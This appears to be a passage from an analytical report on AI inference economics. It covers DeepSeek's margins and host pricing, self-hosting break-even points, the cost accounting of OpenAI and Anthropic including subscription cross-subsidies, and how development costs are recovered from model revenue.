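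The exact revenue total was $562,027. Subtracting the $87,072 cost leaves a profit of $474,955, or 545% of the cost, which DeepSeek called its "theoretical" profit margin. Gross margin, the usual measure, divides profit by revenue instead of cost and comes to 84.5%.

Real income was much lower because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night, according to DeepSeek. It had to collect 15.5% of the theoretical sum to cover the rent, and it probably collected less than that over the year. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reports, citing two people who know the company's finances, that revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was $70.7 million, about ten times that of all 2025. That puts 2025 revenue at about $7 million, while a year of machines at $87,072 a day would cost nearly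 $32 million. The February day may not have been typical, since it came a few weeks after DeepSeek's app became a worldwide sensation.

The account also leaves out staff, training and the night hours charged to research. If DeepSeek had run all 278 servers for the service around the clock, the bill would have been $106,752. But outsiders have more or less confirmed the efficiency. In May 2025 LMSYS nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput on rented H100s with open software, and estimated that output cost about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model.

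DeepSeek's gross margin for January to July 2026 was 82.9% on API sales but 44.6% overall, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), which relays The Information's reporting. The API margin is close to the 84.5% in the 2025 calculation for a theoretical day, so that calculation was a decent guide to the margin on paid API use. The article doesn't explain the gap between the API and overall margins, but the free app is the obvious candidate. If nearly all of the 475 million yuan in revenue came from the API, then serving those customers cost about 80 million yuan and everything else cost about 180 million ($27 million).

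DeepSeek still lost 715 million yuan ($106 million) in those seven months. It spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) renting and buying computing equipment. The loss is much smaller than the spending, presumably because DeepSeek spreads the price of the chips it buys over several years.

In October 2026 DeepSeek reported that one cluster running V4.1 Flash serves 155 trillion tokens a day and earns $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*). The same calculation for the 2025 day gives $12.91. The newer model needs far less computation per token. According to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, it has 552 billion weights but uses only about 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one.

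The $38, like the 545%, is theoretical. 腾讯科技, the technology desk of the Chinese company Tencent, points out that DeepSeek hasn't published the cluster's hardware, its costs or the share of the traffic that is paid for.

### Hosts selling the same model

Any host can offer an open-weight model, and customers can often switch hosts by changing an address and a password in their software. A host that charges much more than the others loses its customers, so competition pushes the price down towards the long-run cost of a busy machine, including rent.

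The table uses V4 Flash as an example. It gives prices per million tokens, per thousand short chats (500 tokens in and 300 out per chat), and per thousand steps by a coding agent (81,000 cached tokens, 7,000 new input tokens and 400 output tokens per step).

| Seller | Cached input | New input | Output | 1,000 short chats | 1,000 agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, June 2026 | $0.003 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $0.15 | $1.30 |
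| DeepSeek from 17 August, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $0.31 | $2.40 |
| DeepSeek from 17 August, peak | $0.015 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $0.62 | $4.80 |
| DeepInfra, standard | $0.018 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.10 | $2.20 |
| DeepInfra, slower "flex" tier | $0.014 | $0.072 | $0.144 | $0.08 | $1.70 |

The August output price comes from Rai (2026), *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. The other August prices are converted from 智东西's yuan figures at the same exchange rate. The cached price for June is calculated from the size of the increase. DeepInfra's prices, from its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, are for the model version DeepSeek released at the end of July.

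DeepInfra sells a short chat with V4 Flash for a third of DeepSeek's off-peak price and a sixth of its peak price. For agents, the two hosts cost nearly the same off-peak, because most of an agent's input is cached and DeepSeek charges less than half as much as DeepInfra for cached input. The cheapest host therefore depends on a customer's mix of tokens. Yotta Labs also sells V4 Flash, at flat rates all day.

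DeepInfra's price also seems fairly close to cost. Its agent steps work out at about $0.025 per million tokens of all kinds. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts the cost of similar agent work on V4 Pro, DeepSeek's larger model, at $0.016 per million tokens on a GPU rented at $4.25 an hour, and $0.009 for a very large company that owns the chip, at a cost of $2.26 an hour. At DeepInfra's price, a host with the $0.016 cost would need to keep its machines about two-thirds full to break even. V4 Flash is smaller and should cost less to run, which leaves some room for staff and profit.

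In May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4 permanent and set off a price war, according to Jiang (2026) in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. By August it was charging several times more, but customers didn't leave in large numbers, even though rivals could sell the same weights. In September The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* put its annualized revenue at more than double the level of a few months earlier, and gave the price rise as one reason. Some buyers probably prefer the maker's own service, which also gets new models first. Yotta Labs, for example, did not yet offer V4.1 Flash when it wrote about the model.

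The high API margin came before that increase, when DeepSeek's prices were near the bottom of the market. I think this means competition drives the price towards an ordinary host's costs, which are well above those of the best host.

A small host can easily lose money. APPSO's *DeepSeek把自家“印钞机”开源了，这才是真的OpenAI* (2026) describes second-tier Chinese hosts whose machines are idle so often that token sales don't cover the electricity, and alleges that some quietly substitute a cheaper model. Buyers comparing prices can't always be sure that two hosts are selling the same model.

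Companies that own the machines can lose money too. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, lost $626 million on revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 腾讯科技. Depreciation and amortisation, mostly the falling value of its equipment, cost $1.39 billion, and interest cost another $640 million. The investors and lenders who paid for the chips therefore bear part of the cost of cheap hosted answers.

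### When running one's own server pays

An organisation that runs the model itself avoids paying the host's mark-up, but needs enough requests of its own to keep the machines busy. Patil's June 2026 study, which showed how batching cuts costs for a small Llama model, was mainly about whether to run a model or pay a host. He tested three open-weight models in two number formats, on one or two H100s, and sent each set-up between 1 and 200 requests per second at random intervals. In each of the 42 runs, he discarded 100 warm-up requests and measured 500 more.

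The cost ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens. The highest figure came from Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that needed both GPUs, at a combined $13.96 an hour:

| Requests per second | Mixtral, cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $15.25 |
| 5 | $3.16 |
| 10 | $1.67 |
| Full load | $0.87 |

At one request per second, self-hosting Mixtral cost more per token than buying output from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was then $15 per million tokens. Patil estimates that self-hosting becomes cheaper than the less expensive closed services at about 1.5 to 2 requests per second. Over 90% of the public calculators he surveyed ignore how heavily the machine is used. A calculator that assumes a full machine would use $0.87 per million tokens at every volume and always find self-hosting cheaper.

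His comparison favors self-hosting in several ways. He compares the full cost of the machine with the output price alone and ignores discounts for cached text and batch work. His single-GPU results also hold only if somebody else pays for the other GPU in the server. And Mixtral is an old model that few people would choose over Sonnet 4.6. But he also paid a cloud company's list price and switched off prompt caching, which makes his costs higher than a careful operator's.

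A fairer test sets self-hosting against a hosted copy of the same model. The sum is simple:

break-even tokens per day = daily cost of the machines ÷ average price per token

Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists the B200 from $3.50 an hour. Two of them have more memory than the two H200s that V4 Flash needs, and cost $168 a day. With two input tokens for every output token and no caching, the break-even volumes are:

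| Paid service | Average price per million tokens | Break-even tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash on DeepInfra | $0.12 | 1.4 billion |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.23 | 720 million |
| V4 Flash on DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.37 | 460 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4.67 | 36 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9.33 | 18 million |

A pair of B200 GPUs would have to serve about 16,000 tokens per second, day and night, to match DeepInfra's price. In Vultr's own test of V4 Flash, an eight-GPU B200 server reached no more than about 57,000 tokens per second, or about 14,000 per pair, so the pair would probably never break even. It would need only about 200 tokens per second to break even against Opus, but the two models are very different, and the saving is real only if V4 Flash can do the work.

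Many organisations process far less than even the lowest of these volumes. Alibaba Cloud's *DeepSeek V4-Flash at Scale* gives the example of a customer-support chatbot that handles roughly 8 million tokens a day. At the prices above, that would cost about $1 a day on DeepInfra, $75 on Opus, or $168 on the two GPUs, not counting the staff to maintain them. *From Hype to ROI* similarly finds that, at security teams' usual number of alerts, the GPUs cost more than the staff time they save.

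Some organisations pay more to run their own models because this gives them control over where their data goes. A token seller told 腾讯科技 that companies worried about data security had begun to install models privately.

### Free access to hosted models

DeepSeek's website and app let anyone use its models without paying or owning a GPU. At the 2025 rates of $0.06 and $0.30 per million tokens, a short chat costs DeepSeek about $0.00012, so a million chats cost $120. Paying API customers and investors cover that cost. Some hosts and marketplaces also offer open-weight models free, usually with a cap on requests, to attract developers who may pay later.

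Caps on free requests matter mostly because of agents. At DeepInfra's prices, a user who sends 50 short chats a day, all within a free limit of 50 requests, uses about 15 cents' worth of computing a month. A user who makes the same number of requests through a coding agent uses about $3.30 worth. Free access therefore suits people trying a model out. A business that depends on it can lose it whenever the host needs the machines for paying customers.

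### Who pays for the development

Someone has to pay for the training, but a host that sells the model pays its developer nothing unless the licence requires it. DeepSeek's money came first from High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, and now comes from outside investors. DeepSeek closed its first funding round in June 2026, for more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), and was soon negotiating a second of the same size at a valuation of 500 billion yuan, 智东西 reported. Those sums are about a hundred times its revenue for the first seven months of the year, so investors are paying for the growth they expect from its paid service. DeepSeek has also hired banks to prepare for a share sale in 2027.

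Giving the model away may help that service grow. V4 Flash became the most used model on OpenRouter in May 2026, and DeepSeek's top three models handled nearly 6 trillion tokens there in a week, according to VentureBeat's *How DeepSeek’s radical architecture is shattering Silicon Valley’s token moat*. Developers who build on a model through any host learn how it behaves and can later move to its maker's API. Outside programmers also improve the software that runs the model, which gives the maker free engineering.

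In October 2026 DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, the software that runs its own service. Cui Tianyi, who leads one of its teams, said the hope was that companies everywhere would deploy DeepSeek's models and make money from them, APPSO reported. The release helps rivals undercut DeepSeek. But DeepSeek charges double at peak hours, so it probably has more demand than its machines can handle, and it loses little when customers it can't serve go to another host of its models. The help to rivals is also limited. Riley notes that DeepSeek kept back its code for managing caches and balancing load, and that the smallest set-up it calls efficient has 128 GPUs.

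Chip makers gain from open-weight models more directly, because every copy needs hardware. Nvidia releases its own open-weight models, called Nemotron, and its engineers also tune other developers' models to run well on its chips. AMD does the same. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, found that V4 Pro was almost unusable on AMD's MI355X when it was released in April, producing one or two tokens per second for each user. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had raised the chip's throughput on the model more than a hundredfold. On Nvidia's B200, software changes alone raised output per megawatt by about 1.7 times in six weeks. Anyone who runs the model gets these gains free, and AMD and Nvidia can recover the cost of the work if they sell more chips.

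DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Huawei's Ascend chips, and DeepInfer runs on both Ascend and Nvidia chips. American export controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy, so a popular model that runs well on Ascend is worth a lot to Huawei and to the Chinese government, which wants domestic chips to succeed.

Large platforms can recover the cost of a free model through their other businesses. Alibaba develops the open-weight Qwen models and also rents out servers. Its tutorial for V4 Flash, a competitor's model, lists four ways to pay, from a charge per token to renting whole machines, so Alibaba earns money whichever open-weight model its customers choose. Meta, which released Llama, earns most of its revenue from advertising. Free models can also help these companies by weakening rivals that depend on selling access to closed ones. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) lists improving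 open-weight models among the reasons that prices are falling.

None of these backers has promised to keep paying. A company that has downloaded V4 Flash can run it for as long as it has the machines, but a developer can decide at any time to keep its next model closed.

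## Do paying customers cover the cost of their answers?

The maker of a closed model can charge for every answer because nobody else can sell the same model. In 2025 OpenAI's customers paid about three times what it cost to compute their answers. The company still lost money because it also had to pay for free users, staff, marketing and research.

### Paying by the token or by the month

Developers and large companies mostly pay for each token they use. Individuals usually pay a flat monthly fee, so heavier use raises the provider's costs but not its revenue.

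Usage fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, according to Sacra. Over the year to September, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each. They averaged $2.2 million apiece and accounted for 74% of revenue. The other 40 million or so customers averaged about $230 for the year, or $19 a month.

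OpenAI depends much more on individuals. Consumers were its largest source of revenue in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relays The Information's reporting on internal documents. ChatGPT Enterprise and other business sales brought in about $2 billion of the $13.1 billion total.

### Margins of 33% and 70%

Press reports gave two different margins for OpenAI in 2025. The Decoder put its adjusted gross margin at 33%, down from 40% in 2024 and below its 46% target. Bergen (2025), in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*, put its *compute margin* at 70% in October, up from 52% at the end of 2024. Both figures can be right because gross margin and compute margin deduct different costs from the same revenue.

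OpenAI's adjusted gross margin seems to subtract the computing for everyone who uses ChatGPT, including people who pay nothing. Compute margin subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, cite a report by The Information that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025, out of more than $8 billion spent on all inference. With $8.8 billion for the total:

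paying users only: ($13.1 billion − $4.5 billion) ÷ $13.1 billion = 66%

all users: ($13.1 billion − $8.8 billion) ÷ $13.1 billion = 33%

The first result is a useful check, since a margin that rose from 52% to 70% by October would average about 65% over the year if weighted by OpenAI's revenue, which was higher in the later months. The second result is much weaker confirmation, because Sevilla and colleagues calculated the $8.8 billion from the reported 33%. An inference cost of exactly $8 billion would have left 39% of revenue.

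OpenAI's gross margin fell in 2025 because inference costs quadrupled while revenue grew about 3.5-fold. At those rates, a cost of 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2024 would have risen to 68 cents, close to the reported change. The Decoder also reports that demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded OpenAI's forecasts, so it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. Anthropic had the same problem a year later.

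### Free users in the accounts

In June 2026 the technology writer Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of AI companies, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. The table, in billions of dollars, is from Zitron (2026), *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Of which charged by Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
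| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Loss from operations | 8.78 | 20.92 | |

In a company's accounts, gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue. OpenAI's gross margin rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025, while its adjusted margin fell from 40% to 33%. The two measures must treat some costs differently, most likely the cost of computing for free users.

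OpenAI's entire cost of revenue is $7.5 billion, less than the $8 billion or more it spent on inference, so at least some of the free users' computing must be elsewhere in the accounts. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI counts it as sales and marketing, since the free version of ChatGPT is mainly how it attracts paying customers. Their evidence is that two reports by The Information disagree about 2024. One put sales and marketing at $300 million for the year, while a later one said that the $2 billion spent in the first half of 2025 was nearly double the 2024 total. Including free users' computing in only the later figures would explain the difference.

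The audited accounts partly support this. Their 2024 figure of $1.11 billion fits the later report, and if computing for free users made up $4.3 billion of the 2025 line, the remaining $1.4 billion would be a normal marketing budget for a company of that size.

Microsoft's charges are evidence against the idea that OpenAI counted the cost of free users' computing as sales and marketing. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. But only $0.53 billion of Microsoft's charges went to sales and marketing, so other suppliers would have had to provide nearly all the rest of the free users' computing.

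Some of the cost of free use may be in cost of revenue. Computing for paying users leaves $3 billion of that line unexplained. Part of the $3 billion is probably Microsoft's cut of OpenAI's sales, which press reports put at 20%, or about $2.6 billion. But documents that Zitron described in an earlier article, *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, show Microsoft receiving only $866 million in the first nine months of 2025. If the cut was that small, perhaps $1.5 billion of the line could be free use. OpenAI hasn't said how it divides the cost of free use. Most of it is probably outside cost of revenue, most likely in sales and marketing, but the accounts don't prove it.

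The choice has a huge effect on the margin:

| Costs subtracted from revenue | Amount | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying users | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Cost of revenue, as audited | $7.5 billion | 43% |
| Computing for all users | $8.8 billion | 33% |
| Audited cost of revenue plus $4.3 billion for free users | $11.8 billion | 10% |

The last row applies only if cost of revenue doesn't already include any of the computing for free users. OpenAI's operating loss is $20.9 billion in every row, because moving a cost between lines doesn't change the total.

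Anthropic's gross margin also depends on how it records sales. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and the computing costs $40. Anthropic's method gives a gross margin of 60%. If it recorded only the $80 it received, the margin would be 50%. Either way, Anthropic has $40 left after the computing cost and the cloud company's cut.

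### Light users and heavy users

A flat fee works like a gym membership, where people who rarely come help pay for those who come every day. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month, and computing costs the provider $2 a month for a light user, $15 for a moderate user and $150 for a heavy user.

| Subscribers | Fees | Computing | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 light, 15 moderate, 5 heavy | $2,000 | $1,135 | $865 |
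| 75 light, 15 moderate, 10 heavy | $2,000 | $1,875 | $125 |
| 75 light, 15 moderate, 10 heavy, with a limit of $60 of computing each | $2,000 | $975 | $1,025 |

In the first row, the light users pay $1,600 and cost $160 to serve, while the five heavy users pay $100 and cost $750. This is a *cross-subsidy*, in which the provider charges one group more than it costs to serve and uses the difference to cover its loss on another. If five light users become heavy users, nearly all the surplus disappears. Agents make that shift easy, since a subscriber can leave one working for hours.

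The mix of subscribers also tends to become less profitable even if no one's habits change, because a flat-price plan is the best deal for the people who use it most. A programmer who would pay hundreds of dollars at API rates has a strong reason to subscribe, while someone who asks two questions a week may stay on the free version. Some companies also take advantage of personal plans. In February 2026, 28% of business spending on OpenAI's chat products went through personal plans instead of the more profitable enterprise ones, according to Ramp figures that Axios reported.

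### A $200 plan and $14,000 of use

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis ran long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's subscriptions until it reached the weekly limits, then priced the same use at API list prices. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports that the top ChatGPT plan gave up to $14,000 of use a month and the top Claude plan about $8,000, though each cost $200.

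The test behind the headline implies that serving tokens costs OpenAI about a quarter of their list price, although the headline treats the list price as the cost. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI breaks even when a subscriber on the $200 plan uses 5.7% of the maximum, which is about $800 of use at list prices. Breaking even at that point means that the $800 of use costs OpenAI the $200 it receives. Anthropic's break-even point of 10% gives the same ratio.

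| Plan | Monthly fee | Maximum use at list prices | Cost of serving it | Provider's loss at maximum use | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, top plan | $200 | $14,000 | $3,500 | $3,300 | 5.7% |
| Claude, top plan | $200 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $1,800 | 10% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | about $700 | $175 | $155 | 11.4% |
| Claude Pro | $20 | about $400 | $100 | $80 | 20% |

The maximum for the two $20 plans follows from their break-even points. The top plans, which both companies call "20x", allow about 20 times as much use for ten times the price, so they break even when customers use about half as large a share of their allowance.

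OpenAI would therefore lose about $3,300 a month on a subscriber who used everything, less than a quarter of the headline $14,000. It doesn't lose $14,000 in sales either, because few people who pay $200 would buy the same tokens at that price. The $3,300 figure relies on SemiAnalysis's estimate that serving costs a quarter of the list price, and OpenAI may have higher or lower costs. If serving cost 40% of the list price, the loss would be $5,400.

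The average subscriber's use matters far more than the maximum, but neither company publishes it. OpenAI's compute margin allows a rough estimate. In 2025, OpenAI spent an average of 34 cents on computing per dollar of revenue. If that held for ChatGPT Plus, a $20 subscriber cost about $6.80 a month to serve. If computing costs a quarter of list price, that paid for $27 of use at list price, or 4% of the maximum. This estimate combines a 2025 margin with 2026 limits, and the margin includes API sales, but it suggests that the average subscriber used well under 11.4% of the maximum, the point at which OpenAI starts to lose money.

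### Limits and meters

Usage limits keep the heaviest subscribers from costing too much. In the example with 100 subscribers, a limit that affected only ten of them raised the surplus from $125 to $1,025. A provider can also tighten a limit without changing the advertised price. If OpenAI halved the allowance on its $200 plan, a subscriber who used the full allowance would cost it $1,750 instead of $3,500. Most subscribers would notice nothing, but heavy users would pay twice as much per token. Anthropic's share-sale filing mentions changing usage limits as a risk, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

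Tighter limits can also drive customers away. TechSpot notes that subscriptions have been central to the growth of both services, so neither company can restrict them freely while they compete for the same users.

Providers can charge for heavy use instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does when Claude subscribers reach their limit. Its self-service Enterprise plan charges at least $20 a month for each employee, plus API rates for every token, Sacra reports. Anthropic also charges $0.08 an hour, on top of the tokens, to run an agent on its servers.

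Metered billing protects the provider even with ordinary office workers. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month, according to Rijo. If all $75 were for tokens at list prices, the computing would cost about $19 at SemiAnalysis's ratio. A flat $20 fee would barely cover that, while metered billing would leave $56 after computing costs. The difference is far larger for a programmer running agents all day.

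With metered billing, the customer bears the risk of heavy use, as Uber found with its coding agents. Flat fees are easier to budget for, which may be why both kinds of plan still exist.

### The case that customers pay too little

Some critics warn that investors' money is keeping prices low for now. Axios went further in March 2026, writing that an AI company effectively loses money on every complex query and that cheap subscriptions are among the most heavily subsidised products. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) points out that a low price may reflect efficient machines or a subsidy, so price lists can't show whether companies lose money on their answers.

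Zitron bases his case on documents about OpenAI's spending at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. According to them, OpenAI's inference bill was $3.8 billion in 2024 and $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. In the first half of 2025 the bill was $5.02 billion, more than the $4.3 billion in revenue that the press had reported for the period. Zitron concluded that OpenAI might be charging less than its answers cost and might have to raise prices. He also doubted the margins of other model makers.

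He acknowledged that he couldn't reconcile these figures with other reports, and they also conflict with the audited accounts he later published. In the earlier article he saw no way for OpenAI to reach $13 billion of revenue in 2025, but the accounts show $13.07 billion. They also show that Microsoft charged OpenAI $6.6 billion outside research for the whole year. If both sets of documents count the same bills, OpenAI counted at least $2 billion of what Azure recorded as inference as research spending. That is plausible, because researchers also run models, for example to test them and to generate training data.

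Even taken at face value, the $8.67 billion includes the cost of serving free users. If paying users accounted for about half of it, as in the figures that Sevilla and colleagues cite, their answers cost roughly $4.4 billion. OpenAI's revenue in those nine months was probably about $8 billion, which would leave a margin of about 45%. That is lower than 66%, but paying customers would still have covered the cost of their own computing.

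Axios's point about discounts is harder to dismiss. It reports that Microsoft sells computing to OpenAI at below-market rates. If so, OpenAI's costs understate what the computing is worth. The size of the discount is unknown, but OpenAI's compute margin would have been 31% if it had paid twice as much for its paying users' computing, and zero if it had paid 2.9 times as much.

The claim about complex queries is true only of flat-rate plans. An API customer who sends a query with 100 times as many tokens pays about 100 times as much, while a subscriber pays nothing extra. A company can therefore have a healthy average margin while losing thousands of dollars a month on a few subscribers.

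Anthropic's figures are the best evidence against the critics, because the business they cover is much larger than it was when most of these arguments appeared. In *AI*, a newsletter article on the share-sale filing, Parekh (2026) calculated that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, with its expensive short-term machines, the figure rose to 58 cents.

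Those amounts include research, so they overstate the cost of serving customers. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure and earned $33.2 billion. Even if all of that spending had gone to serving customers, 43% of revenue would have been left. Counting the cut that cloud companies keep as revenue raises this percentage, while counting research as a cost lowers it. Anthropic doesn't break down the cost by type of customer, so its subscriptions could be losing money while its API sales make up for it.

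A company that covers its computing costs can still lose money. Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when its costs included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

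OpenAI is further from breaking even. In early 2026 it expected to use up $25 billion of cash that year and $57 billion in 2027, and not to generate cash until 2030, according to The Decoder. It once aimed for a gross margin of 70% by 2029, but now expects between 52% and 67% in the coming years.

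## Developing a model against serving it

OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, or 56% of the $34 billion in total costs that Cape Fear Advisors cites from the audited accounts. Running its models for paying and free users cost between $8 billion and $9 billion. For each dollar of revenue, OpenAI spent about $1.47 on development and 67 cents on running models. In 2024, it spent $2.11 on development per dollar of revenue.

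Customers pay towards the cost of serving a model as that cost grows. The company spends the development money before it has any revenue from the model, and gets none of it back if customers prefer a rival's model.

### What development includes

The figure usually quoted for a model's cost, such as $100 million for GPT-4, covers only the *final training run*, which produces the model the company releases. Development costs much more. Before the final run, researchers test new designs and training methods on many smaller models, and most of those experiments yield nothing useful. Some large runs also fail because training becomes unstable or the finished model is no better than the old one. The company also buys data, pays experts to write and grade examples, and pays its own researchers, largely in shares.

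OpenAI doesn't publish a breakdown, but a study of its finances by Sevilla and colleagues allows a rough one. They assumed that about 40% of OpenAI's computing went on running models. If that 40% cost $8.8 billion, the other 60% cost $13.2 billion. They put stock awards for 2025 at $6 billion and average pay at $310,000 plus 40% in benefits. With about 3,000 staff, total staff costs come to $7.3 billion, and 60% of that is $4.4 billion.

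| Part of OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Computing for experiments and training | $13.2 billion |
| Staff, including shares | $4.4 billion |
| Data and everything else | $1.6 billion |
| Total | $19.2 billion |

Microsoft charged OpenAI $10.6 billion for research, which fits the first row if other suppliers provided the rest of the computing. The third row is only a remainder, and it would rise to $4.4 billion if 45% of the computing went to running models.

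The final runs are probably a small part of the first row. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a statement from December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of their training compute, Kaplan added, had usually been too high. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, an H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second. If a run achieves a third of that speed, then at $2 per GPU-hour it costs at most

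10^26 ÷ (3.3 × 10^14 per second) = 3 × 10^11 seconds, or 83 million GPU-hours

83 million × $2 = about $170 million

R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. Ten runs of that size would make up only 17% of it. Kaplan's "most" allows for some bigger models, and Matsuoka's estimate of $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026 may describe those. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements make sense if a laboratory uses most of its research machines for experiments, because experiments are how it finds better algorithms.

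### Answers needed to repay a model

A model repays its development when the surplus on its answers adds up to what the company spent:

answers needed = development cost ÷ (income per answer − serving cost per answer)

In the opening example, a model costs $100 million to develop and $0.002 per answer to serve. If each answer brings in $0.004, the surplus is $0.002 per answer, and it takes 50 billion answers to recover the development cost.

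| Average income per answer | Surplus per answer | Answers needed to repay $100 million | To repay $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.010 | $0.008 | 12.5 billion | 188 billion |
| $0.004 | $0.002 | 50 billion | 750 billion |
| $0.0025 | $0.0005 | 200 billion | 3 trillion |
| $0.002 | none | never | never |

The average revenue per answer has to include free answers. If half the answers bring in $0.004 and half bring in nothing, the average is $0.002, and the model never repays any of its development cost, however popular it becomes.

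The other limit is how long a model stays on sale. To reach 50 billion answers, a model sold for two years must produce about 68 million a day, and one sold for four months must produce about 417 million.

Most models fade rather than vanish. If a model's daily use halved every twelve weeks (84 days) from launch, about as fast as leading models lose share on OpenRouter, its lifetime total would be

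launch-day answers × 84 ÷ 0.69 = launch-day answers × 121

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A model that started at 300 million answers a day would give about 36 billion in total, even if it stayed on sale for another ten years. To reach 50 billion, it would have to start at about 413 million a day. This calculation is too pessimistic for a growing market, where a model with half its earlier share can still give more answers than before, but it explains why companies care so much about the first few months.

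The formula helps a company decide whether to develop a model, but not whether to keep serving one it has already paid to develop. The company gains by selling answers from an old model as long as each answer brings in more than it costs to compute, even if the model never earns back its development cost.

### Does each model repay itself?

Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both argued that each model earns enough to cover its own research and development, and that its developer loses money only because it is already paying for a bigger successor. Here is how that could work, with invented figures in billions of dollars. Each model earns twice its development cost in the following year, and each costs five times as much as the last until spending levels off in the fourth year.

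| Year | Surplus from last year's model | Development of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | +25 |

The losses grow for three years even though every model is a good investment, and they disappear as soon as development spending stops growing. If each model earned back only 40% of its cost, the fourth year would bring in $10 billion against $25 billion of spending. The company would keep losing $15 billion a year until it cut research or earned more from each model. An outsider who sees only the first three years of losses can't easily tell which kind of company it is.

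Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-5. They published the study with Epoch AI in January 2026 and revised it in March, raising their estimate of OpenAI's inference costs and removing free users' computing from the marketing figure. OpenAI reports its finances for the whole company, so they couldn't isolate a single model. Instead, they counted everything OpenAI sold between 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and 11 December, when GPT-5.2 replaced it. They called this the "GPT-5 bundle", which includes older models such as GPT-4o.

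They estimated revenue from two reported figures. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and was about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming smooth growth between the two, revenue averaged roughly $1.5 billion a month, or $6.1 billion over the 127 days. For inference, they assumed the bundle's share of the year's $8.8 billion cost was the same as its share of the year's revenue, which gives $4.1 billion. They added $0.2 billion for other equipment.

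| GPT-5 bundle, August to December 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference for paying and free users, and other equipment | 4.3 |
| Staff who run and sell the products | 1.2 |
| Sales and marketing, without free users' computing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Left before research and development | −0.1 |

Subtracting only the first cost leaves a gross margin of about 30%. To test how much the result depended on their inputs, Sevilla and colleagues repeatedly drew each input at random from a plausible range. Nine in ten of the resulting gross margins fell between 25% and 45%. The margin after all the costs in the table centred on −5%, with a range from −30% to 10%. These figures exclude Microsoft's reported 20% share of revenue, which would take another $1.2 billion.

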